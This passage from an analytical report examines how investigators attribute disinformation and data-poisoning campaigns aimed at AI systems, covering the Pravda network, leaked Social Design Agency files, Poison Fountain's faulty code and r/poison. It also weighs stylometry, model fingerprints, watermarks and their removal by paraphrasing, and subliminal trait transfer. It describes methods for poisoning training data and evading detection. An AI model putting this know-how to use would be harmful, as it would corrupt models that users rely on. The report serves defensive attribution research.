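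The alternative explanations are less convincing together than separately, because ordinary shared hosting would not explain the logo or the advertising code. Viginum considers it confirmed that TigerWeb had a role in creating and administering the network.

The evidence links the earliest sites more firmly to Shevchenko than to TigerWeb. Viginum dates TigerWeb's founding to 2015, two years after those sites appeared. DFRLab says the company began calling itself an agency in 2013 and formally registered in 2019.

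Neither investigation identifies a sponsor. Viginum suggests that TigerWeb may be a service provider for an "operator" that Viginum could not identify. In this report's terms, TigerWeb would then be the operator and the unknown client the sponsor. DFRLab found an online review from crimea-news.com, one of the early sites, thanking TigerWeb for building a news aggregator the site had ordered. If the review is genuine, TigerWeb built that site for a client, but the review doesn't show who paid for the later sites.

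Viginum also raised, as a hypothesis, a link to Inforos, a network that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence. Both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018, and Pravda had republished material by a writer for an Inforos-linked site. This evidence is weak. Viginum says Shevchenko's job at another company and TigerWeb's launch could explain the slowdown, and Pravda republishes so many sources that some overlap is unsurprising.

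Under a framework published by NATO, analysts separate technical, behavioural and contextual evidence and state their confidence. The technical evidence that the Pravda sites share infrastructure is strong, but the evidence for a particular sponsor is mostly contextual, such as Shevchenko's past work for a company controlled by Crimea's Russian-backed government.

### Growth and dependence on Telegram

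EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that the network had expanded significantly within weeks of being exposed by Viginum's report. By early 2025, according to DFRLab, it used 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions.

By then, most of the newer sites had moved under a single domain, news-pravda.com. An analyst counting domains would therefore have seen this part of the network shrink while it was growing. Common Crawl also collected tens of thousands of its English-language pages, as described in the previous section.

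The number of articles rose as well. Viginum counted 152,464 on the first five Pravda sites in less than three months of 2023. DFRLab reported a total of more than 3.7 million in *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, published in April 2025. Its dataset leaves out many of the sites for Ukrainian cities and the network's older versions, which may explain why the total is barely higher than the estimate quoted earlier of over 3.6 million in a single year.

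Viginum found that the network copied its material from Russian news agencies, official websites and social media accounts, most of them on Telegram. Machine translation left mistakes, such as "the Column" for Catherine Colonna, the French foreign minister. One of the main French-language sources was a Telegram channel with 474 subscribers, created about two months before the site.

In DFRLab's data, the five most-cited news organisations were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, with about 437,000 mentions combined. The most-cited Telegram channel, which is in French, had 53,600 mentions. In Ukraine and Moldova, the leading sources were all pro-Russian Telegram channels. InfoDefense, a separate network of more than 50 channels, was among the ten most-cited sources for 28 countries and regions.

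### Merging two parties or splitting one

Copied articles can lead an analyst to treat separate parties as one. Comparing text alone would link Pravda to TASS, InfoDefense and any honest newspaper that published the same agency report. Server records and advertising codes help separate them, since a site can copy an article without sharing its author's server.

Shared infrastructure can also make unrelated websites appear to have the same operator. DFRLab notes that several country sites shared one server address in 2024. That address is in a range belonging to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a huge number of unrelated websites. In this case, the sites' names, registration dates and common design are better evidence of a common operator than the address.

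Two campaigns may have different operators even if one promotes the other's articles. Viginum observed 304 automated accounts from the Doppelgänger campaign sharing Pravda articles on X. The campaigns may have had a common sponsor, but the accounts shared only six different Pravda links, and anyone can promote a public web page.

The opposite error is to split one party into several. DFRLab mapped the tags that connect different language versions of a page and found that Pravda's sites formed French, German, Balkan, English and Eastern European clusters. Text and language would suggest that these are several groups, although their common interface shows they are one. Contractors cause a similar problem, since separate servers and designs would correctly identify North and South as two operators but would not show that they share a sponsor.

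A second trace can reduce either error, depending on how the analyst uses it. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, and two traces each match 1% of unrelated pairs and 80% of pairs with a common operator. If the traces are independent, combining them gives these results:

| Rule for linking two sites | Unrelated pairs linked | Related pairs linked |
|---|---|---|
| One trace matches | 1% | 80% |
| Both traces match | 0.01% | 64% |
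| Either trace matches | 1.99% | 96% |

There are 499,500 possible pairs, so if nearly all are unrelated, the first rule produces about 5,000 false links. Requiring both traces cuts this to about 50, which makes merging separate operators less likely, but it misses more true links. Accepting either trace makes splitting one operator into several less likely, but it produces roughly twice as many false links as the first rule. Silva and colleagues compromise by multiplying the p-values, so two moderately unusual matches can count as much as one very unusual match.

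The traces have to be independent. A favicon and a page template may both come from the same free design, in which case the second adds almost no evidence. Shared wording and a shared advertising account are a better combination, because copying an article doesn't normally copy the account that receives the income.

The second trace has to come from the client's side to reveal a common sponsor behind North and South. If both groups of sites published the same unusual cost figure for the dam on the same morning, before it had appeared anywhere else, they probably had a common source. That source could be a paying client or a leaked document.

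### What removing duplicates destroys

Suppose North publishes the same 50 articles on each of 100 sites. In the raw archive, every pair of these sites has a Jaccard similarity of 1. After a developer removes exact duplicates, only 50 of the 5,000 pages remain, one copy of each article, so every pair of sites has a similarity of 0. An analyst who ran the audit on the deduplicated archive would find no shared articles and might conclude that the sites were independent.

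Deleting the copies also removes their publication times, which could have shown that all 100 sites published within a minute. It can shrink a cluster of 100 sites to 50 or fewer, because some sites may have no pages left.

Developers can remove duplicates without losing this information if they record each deleted page's address, fetch time and text fingerprint. Olmo 3's developers removed about 26 billion exact copies. At 100 bytes per entry, a record of all of them would take about 2.6 terabytes, which is small compared with the archive.

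*Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) presents a searchable version of Common Crawl's news archive with duplicates left in place. It contains 1.36 billion articles from about 103,000 domains, and a search for an exact phrase typically takes a few milliseconds. An investigator can use it to find other copies of a suspicious passage and see where and when they appeared. But the archive mostly covers sites that offer news feeds, so some of a campaign's sites may be missing.

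## Campaigns known from leaks and public declarations

Viginum and DFRLab had to work out who ran the Pravda network from traces on its websites. For a few other campaigns, the organisers' plans are available because someone leaked them or the organisers announced them. Analysts can therefore compare those plans with what they infer from the clues.

### The Social Design Agency files

The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger, for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. In May 2026, unknown hackers said they had broken into SDA's network and published a large collection of documents, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). Baker and Bengani reviewed 73 leaked files for the Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026).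 The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

Media.am considered the files most likely genuine but warned that someone could have mixed in forgeries. Most of the files have no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that the content and style matched SDA documents released in 2024. The best technical check used 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing system. Historical internet address records confirmed that the sites had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address that also appears in the files. These records support the files' authenticity but don't prove that each one is genuine, because a forger could have built fake screenshots around real sites. The records also can't confirm the agency's claims about its own output.

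### What SDA planned and what reporters found

One file, "Projects 2026", lists the agency's current operations with monthly targets. Its metadata dates it to 15 January 2026, and the Khodorkovsky blog published an English translation as *Projects 2026*. Two of the projects are "self-populating knowledge bases", copies of Wikipedia in which staff rewrite selected articles. A third is a fake think tank, and a fourth is Yerevan First, a news site aimed at Armenians in Russia.

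| Project | SDA's claims and monthly targets | What reporters found online |
|---|---|---|
| German encyclopaedia | Over 200,000 pages assembled, 100 articles to edit | No site identified |
| Armenian encyclopaedia | Over 50,000 pages assembled, 100 articles to edit | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia |
| Think tank | Four sites with about 230 texts in total | One site in English |
| Yerevan First | 200 long articles and 200 news items | A working news site with very few followers |

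At 100 edited articles a month, SDA staff would alter 1,200 in a year, or 0.6% of the German figure of 200,000 pages. The rest would be ordinary encyclopaedia text, which a developer's duplicate filter would mostly discard. The filter might also treat an altered article as a near-copy of the original, but the altered version could survive if the filter keeps the latest copy, as Olmo 3's does.

The page counts may also be too high. The Insider's *“Pashinyan’s illness,” “looming war with Russia,” and “gas chambers on Mount Ararat”* warns that SDA may have exaggerated them for its reports to the Kremlin. The agency had promised that Yerevan First would reach up to 2.5 million people a month, but in May 2026 the site had 81 followers on VK, a Russian social network, and six on Facebook.

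The target that concerns AI most directly is the least clear. It translates as "'Training' 6 AI platforms on the edited articles — 500 per month". Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, a version of an investigation by the German news site t-online, interprets this as feeding about 500 hand-edited articles a month into the platforms. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) reports that SDA would add 500 pages a month. Each reading is hard to reconcile with a target of only 100 edited articles. The 500 may count submissions or chatbot conversations. Whatever it counts, it measures the agency's activity, because outsiders can't decide what ChatGPT learns.

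Other accounts overstate the plans. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, SDA's goal was more than 50,000 clone websites, but the translated file refers to 50,000 pages in a database. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, treats the harm as having already happened. None of these reports identifies an SDA page in a training corpus or a chatbot answer that changed because of one. The monitor's conclusion would need evidence like that from DFRLab's completion test.

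The Armenian sites had little time to reach a model. Their owners registered them in January and the hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, so Common Crawl, which crawls the web roughly monthly, could have captured them about five times at most. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that models may be more vulnerable to manipulation in smaller languages, where companies have fewer specialists to spot it. However, the copied pages the reporters describe were in Russian, which has far more competing text than Armenian.

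### Matching the Armenian sites to the agency

Baker and Bengani found the three Armenian sites, spyurk.cyou, sevan.info and khachkar.info, at the same internet address. The sites' subject, format and registration dates fit the plan, but anyone can copy Wikipedia pages about Armenia.

A better clue came from sites run by SNG Media, a company that works with SDA. These sites credited pictures to spyurk.cyou even though the same pictures were available from Wikipedia, Shutterstock or social media. The Insider found that ordinary visitors couldn't open spyurk.cyou, so an unrelated publisher would have had little reason to cite it. The Insider also reports that SDA staff log in to SNG Media's publishing system through SDA's private network. This is stronger evidence of a link between the two organisations than anything on the pages, but only someone with inside access could have seen it.

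The hosting records were partly meant to mislead. SDA planned to host the Armenian encyclopaedia in Turkey so that a "Turkish trace" would hide its Russian origin, and the company hosting spyurk.cyou did have an office there. An investigator who relied on hosting could have blamed a Turkish party. Grouping sites by server would also have separated these from SDA's others, almost all of which shared the Russian address.

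Publication dates could mislead too. Yerevan First displays articles dated 2017 to 2020, although its owner registered the domain only in 2021. The Insider found that the older articles came from another SNG Media site. Fetch times in a web archive can expose this kind of backdating.

### One government office and several operators

SDA was one of several Russian operations targeting Armenia before its parliamentary election on 7 June 2026. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against the country by Storm-1516, an operation that spreads fabricated stories. A third operation, Matryoshka, had published 343 fake videos about Armenia by early May, according to a count that The Insider cites.

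Format distinguishes these three operations better than subject or shared stories do. All three attacked Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, and Yerevan First republished stories that Storm-1516 had invented. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, SDA built encyclopaedias and news sites meant to last, while Storm-1516 has mostly used a new website for each story since 2025. Matryoshka specialises in videos that imitate established news outlets. But Storm-1516 has also used such videos, with Euronews and BBC branding, according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, so format is less reliable for identifying the source of a single item.

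The leak contains evidence about coordination that cannot be found on the websites. It includes chats in which Sofiya Zakharova, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration, discussed funding and approvals. JAMnews reports that the files also contain prices, such as 1.5 million roubles a month to run a supposed research centre in Israel. According to JAMnews, the Armenian group that first reported on some of the files concluded that a single centre, the Presidential Administration, coordinates the campaigns.

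The relationship between the operators is less certain. One message celebrates "success in Armenia" after a false story that Pashinyan had bought a villa in Marseille, a story researchers had already attributed to Storm-1516. According to JAMnews, someone using the name Edward Bernays sent it to Zakharova. gnidaproject, which suspects that "Bernays" has ties to Russian military intelligence, writes that Zakharova shared the report with him. The Insider attributes the message to a Doppelgänger employee writing to her superiors. These accounts imply different chains of command.

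Reporters have also named different operators based on the same files. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links a false story about the Ukrainian president's mother to SDA. gnidaproject had attributed it to Storm-1516 and says that group wrote the leaked report on its success. Baker and Bengani also treat it as a Storm-1516 story and describe SDA as tracking its reach. All of them connect the operators to the Kremlin, so the leak is stronger evidence of who sponsored the work than of who did it, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

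### Poison Fountain: many hosts and one source

Poison Fountain began in January 2026 with a public appeal to website owners to serve AI crawlers material that the project supplies, mainly code containing errors. Futurism quotes a statement on the project's website: "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source inside the project told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people are involved, some of whom work at such companies. These reports offer no independent support for either claim.

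Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the project's output in *Anti-AI in the Wild* and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of code models, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The filters check the form of code, not whether it works, so passing them is weak evidence that a file is safe to train on.

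Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, a public web archive. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents there from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Some of those documents came from tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, so fewer than 564 came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also found one page in FineWeb, a finished training dataset, but it came from a tarpit called Nepenthes. A crawler had captured it in early 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

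None of this shows that the project has damaged a model. Although 564 is more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their experiments, those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain supplies many different errors and has no announced trigger. Its aim is closer to the general damage that Halder and colleagues modelled, which shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share of the corpus falls.

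The project makes it hard to count the parties involved. If 300 site owners took part, their servers, registration records, page designs and advertising accounts would indicate 300 operators, but the planted material would indicate one source. Both counts are right, because the owners control the websites while the project controls the faulty code. In this report's terms, the project is therefore the party, although each owner also chose to pass the code on.

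The owners are carrying out a common plan, but each could have read about it separately, and they may never have been in contact. A search for private messages between them might therefore find nothing. The sites in the Pravda network, by contrast, shared both content and infrastructure.

Newspapers that reprint the same agency report also look like many hosts with one source. An investigator could tell them apart from sites serving Poison Fountain's material by comparing the page a crawler receives with the page an ordinary visitor sees, since Poison Fountain intends its material for crawlers and newspapers publish for people. Looking for identical text across sites would be less reliable, because the project promises a "practically endless" supply and two sites may never serve the same file.

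### r/poison: one host and many authors

The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, describes itself as a community for discussing data poisoning and AI scrapers. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026). Gray reports that such groups coordinated posts that led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. The summary has apparently been corrected since.

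This is better evidence of an effect than there is for SDA or Poison Fountain, but the effect was probably on retrieval, since the invented death was less than 11 weeks old when Gray wrote about it. Removing or outranking the posts could therefore fix the answer without changing the model.

Follower counts are a poor measure of how many people poison data, since people can follow a group out of curiosity. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI in 25 Reddit communities, which did not include r/poison. Only 151 of these posts (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, though the researchers counted most posts about image-altering tools separately. A separate group devoted to Poison Fountain had 306 posts by mid-June 2026.

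Claims to have taken part are also hard to verify. In discussions of nine tools, Zhang and colleagues found 57 threads in which someone claimed to have deployed one. They also found scepticism in 46.1% of the threads announcing tools in anti-AI communities, so even sympathetic readers often doubted what the tools could do.

### Companies that want better answers

Companies have a commercial reason to influence AI answers. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poison groups do much the same thing as brands that tailor web pages to AI search engines. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking promoted himself in this way, although he was testing chatbots and not selling anything.

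Evidence from inside commercial campaigns is scarcer than evidence about political ones. The closest documented case concerns reputations rather than products. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that partners at a London public relations firm had ordered paid changes to Wikipedia, according to beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026). The Bureau noted that chatbots use Wikipedia as a key source, so such changes could reach AI answers. But clients had reasons to pay for flattering Wikipedia articles long before chatbots existed, so the edits alone don't show an intention to influence a model.

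Here the firm that arranged the work and the clients who benefited from it are different parties, like North and the construction company in the dam example. Wikipedia's public edit histories show which account made each change, but not who paid for it. A company that promotes itself on its own website is easier to identify, but if it hires a firm to place the same claims on apparently independent review sites, an investigator faces the same problem as with political propaganda.

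### Which clues separate the cases

| Case | Publishers | Content sources and sponsors | Coordination | Aim | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | The agency and SNG Media, with dozens of sites | Copied and rewritten articles, for the Presidential Administration | Central direction | Promote pro-Kremlin claims | Shared servers, copied pages, odd picture credits |
| Poison Fountain | An unknown number of site owners | One supplied stream, no known sponsor | Public appeal | Damage AI models | Faulty code on unrelated sites |
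| r/poison | An unknown share of 46,000 followers | Users' own posts, no known sponsor | Open discussion | Mislead AI systems | The same false story on one forum |
| Paid Wikipedia edits | Accounts working for a PR firm | Changes ordered by the firm for its clients | Commercial contract | Improve clients' reputations | Edit histories |

Grouping by host would give the wrong number of organisers in every row. It would split SDA's sites into at least two groups and Poison Fountain into as many groups as it has volunteers. On Reddit and Wikipedia, it would group organised accounts with millions of unrelated ones.

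Comparing content corrects some of these mistakes but introduces others. It would connect Poison Fountain's volunteers to a common source if the faulty code has some recognisable feature. It would not connect SDA's encyclopaedias to its think tank, because the encyclopaedias copy Wikipedia and the think tank rewrites papers from research institutes. The best public clue for those projects was the picture credits, which linked sites that otherwise had little in common.

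The direction of the errors is more helpful for distinguishing types of campaign. SDA's changes consistently favour Russia and damage particular politicians, and the paid Wikipedia edits favour particular clients, but Poison Fountain's faulty code benefits no candidate or company. An analyst who finds a group of false pages can narrow the list of possible sponsors by asking who, if anyone, gains from them. This can't separate operators with the same goal, such as SDA and Storm-1516 in Armenia, and it could mislead the analyst if a rival published clumsy praise to embarrass the supposed beneficiary.

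Timing is little help in detecting coordination in these cases. Several operations increased their attacks on Pashinyan before the election, but every party interested in the outcome had the same deadline. The reports also don't compare the sites' publication times closely enough to test whether different operators released material together.

### Why these cases may be unusual

Leaks mostly expose campaigns that keep extensive written records. SDA set monthly targets, counted views and prepared reports for its client, so hackers had many documents to steal. It had also suffered an earlier leak in 2024. A small group that spoke in person and published 250 documents would leave far fewer records to leak.

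Even the leak covers only part of SDA's work. gnidaproject concludes that the leaked chats very likely came from Zakharova's account, so conversations that did not include her would be missing. Reporters also searched for Armenian copies of Wikipedia because they had read a plan for them, so they could easily have missed sites that departed from the plan.

Public campaigns are unusual because they have to advertise. Poison Fountain needs volunteers, and r/poison needs readers. Seeking publicity may also lead them to exaggerate their success, just as an agency may exaggerate to please a client. A poisoner who wants one hidden backdoor has no reason to advertise or exaggerate.

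These biases can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose there are 20 campaigns, and four become known through leaks. All four used shared servers, but only one of the other 16 did. A detector based on shared servers would find 100% of the known campaigns but only 25% of all campaigns (five of 20), and nobody could calculate the second figure from the known cases.

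## Why machine-generated text weakens attribution

When an analyst finds 400 suspicious pages about the dam, software can now often determine whether a language model wrote them, and sometimes which model. Attribution depends on knowing who ordered the pages, but text from a shared model contains few clues about this.

### Style as a clue to the author

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of language, such as favourite words, sentence structures or reading difficulty. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) adds meaning and overall style, such as formality or sarcasm. Stylometry can be used to link identities and detect plagiarism, according to Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*.

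These habits are distinctive enough for a small language model to learn. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also confirmed that R. P. Thompson wrote the 15th *Oz* book, originally attributed to L. Frank Baum.

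A comparison like this might link the news sites to the engineering blogs if one copywriter at North wrote both by hand, but if a chatbot wrote them, the analyst would mostly be measuring the chatbot's writing style.

The newest large models can sometimes name a text's author without any other writing samples to compare it with. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. The first row of the table shows results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the next five rows show results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the last row covers all the models tested.

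| Question | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model write it? | 24 public datasets | Found 97% of fully generated texts, wrongly flagged 0.01% of English human texts |
| Which developer's model? | Generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models | 99.8% correct |
| Which developer's model? | Generated by models from eight other developers | 35.1% correct |
| Which exact model? | Generated by 34 models | 10.7% correct |
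| Which person? | Anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 55% correct |
| Which person? | Recent Reddit comments | 31% correct |
| Which person? | Published peer reviews that a detector labelled as AI-generated | 1–4% correct |

Fable 5.2 was better at naming people when it had probably seen more of their writing. It identified the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the same forum during the previous year, but 2% of comments by users with no posts there in that period. A contractor's anonymous copywriters would probably be closer to the second group.

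The low figure for generated reviews is suggestive, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The prompt asked for a human author, and people who use AI to write reviews may differ from those who don't. Desai and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the same texts before and after Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, rewrote them to hide their authors' style while keeping the meaning. Two models identified who wrote about 41% of a set of private peer reviews before the rewriting and about 15% after it. For a set of research papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

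The difference suggests that subject matter can identify an author even after the author's style is gone. This may help attribute commissioned text, because the client often supplies the facts and arguments. An unusual cost figure for the dam could remain in the text however much it was rewritten. But it would point to whoever supplied the figure, who might be neither the writer nor the client.

Rewriting can also give a text a misleading author profile. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers to predict writers' traits from their texts. After a language model rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often predicted that the writers belonged to older age groups and had stronger moral concerns. An analyst who profiled North's and South's writers from rewritten articles might find a similarity that came from the rewriting.

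### Recognising the model

A model fingerprint is an unplanned pattern of wording or punctuation in a model's output. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that classifiers trained on model outputs could identify the source model with very high accuracy. Such patterns can reveal a text's origin even after paraphrasing or translation, according to the review of earlier research in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026). A fingerprint might therefore link a French page to a German one even if they share no wording.

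A textual fingerprint shared by two pages would show only that the same model, or a similar one, wrote both. Suppose half of all operators use one developer's models, 30% use another's and 20% use a third's. Even a fingerprint that always identified the developer correctly would then match 38% of unrelated pairs of operators (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

Fingerprints can also point to the wrong developer. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. This fits reports that Chinese developers trained models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. If North used Claude and South used Kimi K3, an analyst could conclude that both used Claude.

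Knowing the exact version of a model would narrow the search more, but the version is much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 identified the right version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Its answer was usually an older model from the same developer.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately adds to its model's output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the previous token and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green tokens, and a detector that knows the rule counts them.

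For example, if half of the vocabulary is green at every step, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones. The standard deviation is about seven, so a text with 140 green tokens is almost six standard deviations above average and is very unlikely to be unmarked.

Paraphrasing can remove a text's watermark. In 2023 tests, repeatedly paraphrasing passages of about 300 tokens reduced detection from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. These tests used older models and watermarks, so they don't show how well current watermarks withstand paraphrasing.

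An intact watermark identifies the provider, but a provider normally uses the same watermarking rule for all its customers. The watermark would therefore link North's articles to South's, and to every honest page written with the same service. A provider could give each customer a different mark, but it would still need its account records to connect a mark with a name.

### A limit on any detector

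Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector. The limit depends on total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. TV is the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. An event might be "the article opens with jobs". TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

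For a detector that judges one text at a time,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose North and South use the same model with slightly different instructions. North's articles open with jobs 60% of the time and with flood protection 40% of the time, while South's are split evenly. If the articles are otherwise alike, TV is 0.1 and the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595. The best detector scores only 0.55, because not every pair of sources reaches the bound. A score of 0.9 would require a TV of at least 0.55.

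If two firms, North and South, give the same model the same instructions, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of their texts is 0, and no detector can do better than guessing which firm ordered a text. If North asks for articles about safety and South for articles about cost, TV may be close to 1. But the detector would then be separating the articles by subject, and it would do so just as well if North had ordered both sets.

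Using one model as an editor has a similar effect. Suppose both firms write their own drafts and run them through the same model with the same instructions. Editing can reduce the total variation distance between the firms' articles or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it, because the finished text can't reveal more about which firm wrote it than the draft did.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected human and generated text to become harder to tell apart as models imitated people more closely. The 2026 results don't show this so far. A detector's success rate can't exceed its false alarm rate plus the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text, so finding 97% of generated texts with 0.01% false alarms requires a TV of about 0.97 in those datasets. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't rule out reliable detection when the TV is that high. It can rule out reliably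 distinguishing the texts of two customers of one model if they write similar instructions.

Even telling whether a text is machine-generated is less certain when the text is new. Desai and colleagues tested models on news articles published after all the models had been released. The leading models flagged 0.5–5% of the articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled human. Some of these flags may have been correct, because nobody had verified who wrote the articles.

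### Many texts from one source

In a direct reply, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that the limit becomes much weaker if a detector can judge many texts from one source together. They proved that the number of texts needed grows at least in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)),

where A is the desired AUROC. Halving TV therefore takes about four times as many texts.

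In the example of the two openings, an analyst could count how many of a source's articles open with jobs. The table gives the best AUROC for this method, assuming each article's opening is independent of the others.

| Articles from each source | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.998 |

A difference too small to classify one article can be enough to distinguish two collections of 400 articles. This helps an analyst who already has such collections. The paper's motivating case is a Twitter account whose posts are either all from a bot or all from a person, so the posts are already grouped.

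An analyst investigating a web corpus often has to work out first which articles came from the same source. If a quarter of the articles in each collection came from the other firm, the total variation distance between the collections would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the analyst would need about four times as many articles to tell them apart. Grouping by domain would fail if a poisoner used a separate domain for each article, which is a version of the Sybil problem.

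Grouping by website is reasonable if one party controls everything on the site. The method can then test whether two sites publish measurably different text. However, a difference wouldn't prove that the sites have different operators, since one operator may give each site its own instructions. And if two parties use the same model in exactly the same way, the total variation distance between their text distributions is 0, so no number of articles can distinguish them.

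### How a style match loses its value

Bayes' rule shows how much a weaker clue matters. It multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by the probability of seeing the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers in this section are invented.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that two websites about dams share an operator, before comparing their writing styles. If authors write by hand, and styles match in 50% of pairs with a common operator and 1% of unrelated pairs, a match raises that chance to about 34%. If most authors use the same model, and styles match in 90% of related pairs and 60% of unrelated pairs, a match raises it to only about 1.5%.

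| | Authors write by hand | Most authors use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Match if the operator is the same | 50% | 90% |
| Match if the operators are different | 1% | 60% |
| Factor | 50 | 1.5 |
| Odds after a match | 50 to 99 | 1.5 to 99 |
| Probability of a common operator | 34% | 1.5% |

The match becomes more common and much less informative. An analyst who still used the old factor of 50 would expect 336 of 1,000 matching pairs to share an operator, when only about 15 would.

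Other evidence can make up for the weaker style match. If the sites also share an advertising account, an independent clue with a factor of 200, the probability rises to 99% with handwritten text and 75% with generated text. The advertising account alone would give 67%, so the style match adds little when the text is generated.

The factor also depends on how the analyst measures style. If the sites share a rare factual mistake that the model doesn't normally make, the match could still be strong evidence. The analyst could check how rare the mistake is by generating many articles on the subject with the same model and counting how often it appears.

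### Traits without visible content

Generated data can also influence a model in ways that nobody can see by reading the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and removed any outputs that referred to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a "student" model trained on the remaining numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

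This happens partly because training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof from the original work that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs has this effect if the two models share the same starting parameters, so the numbers don't need to have any connection to owls.

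Gisler and colleagues used a teacher model that favoured one animal to paraphrase ordinary sentences about unrelated subjects. Software removed unfaithful paraphrases and any that mentioned the animal. The student, which started from the same model, still became 19 percentage points more likely to choose that animal when it was the dolphin and 11 points more likely when it was the eagle. The effects were small for two other animals and not statistically significant for another. When a teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

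If something similar happened with opinions about the dam, a search for pages that praise it would miss the cause. But the experiments concern the fine-tuning of particular models, mostly with harmless preferences, and they disagree about when the effect occurs:

- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, changed between training and testing. In one case, the share of answers that named the wolf fell from 50% to about 13%, close to the 9% before training.
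- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect requires neither an adapter of this kind nor a shared starting point, model size or design.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a large difference between model families. After training on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of answers and a Llama student in only a few percent.

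A shared base model seems to strengthen transfer but may not be necessary for it. These studies don't show whether a few generated pages scattered through a pretraining corpus would have any effect.

### Whether filtering or paraphrasing helps

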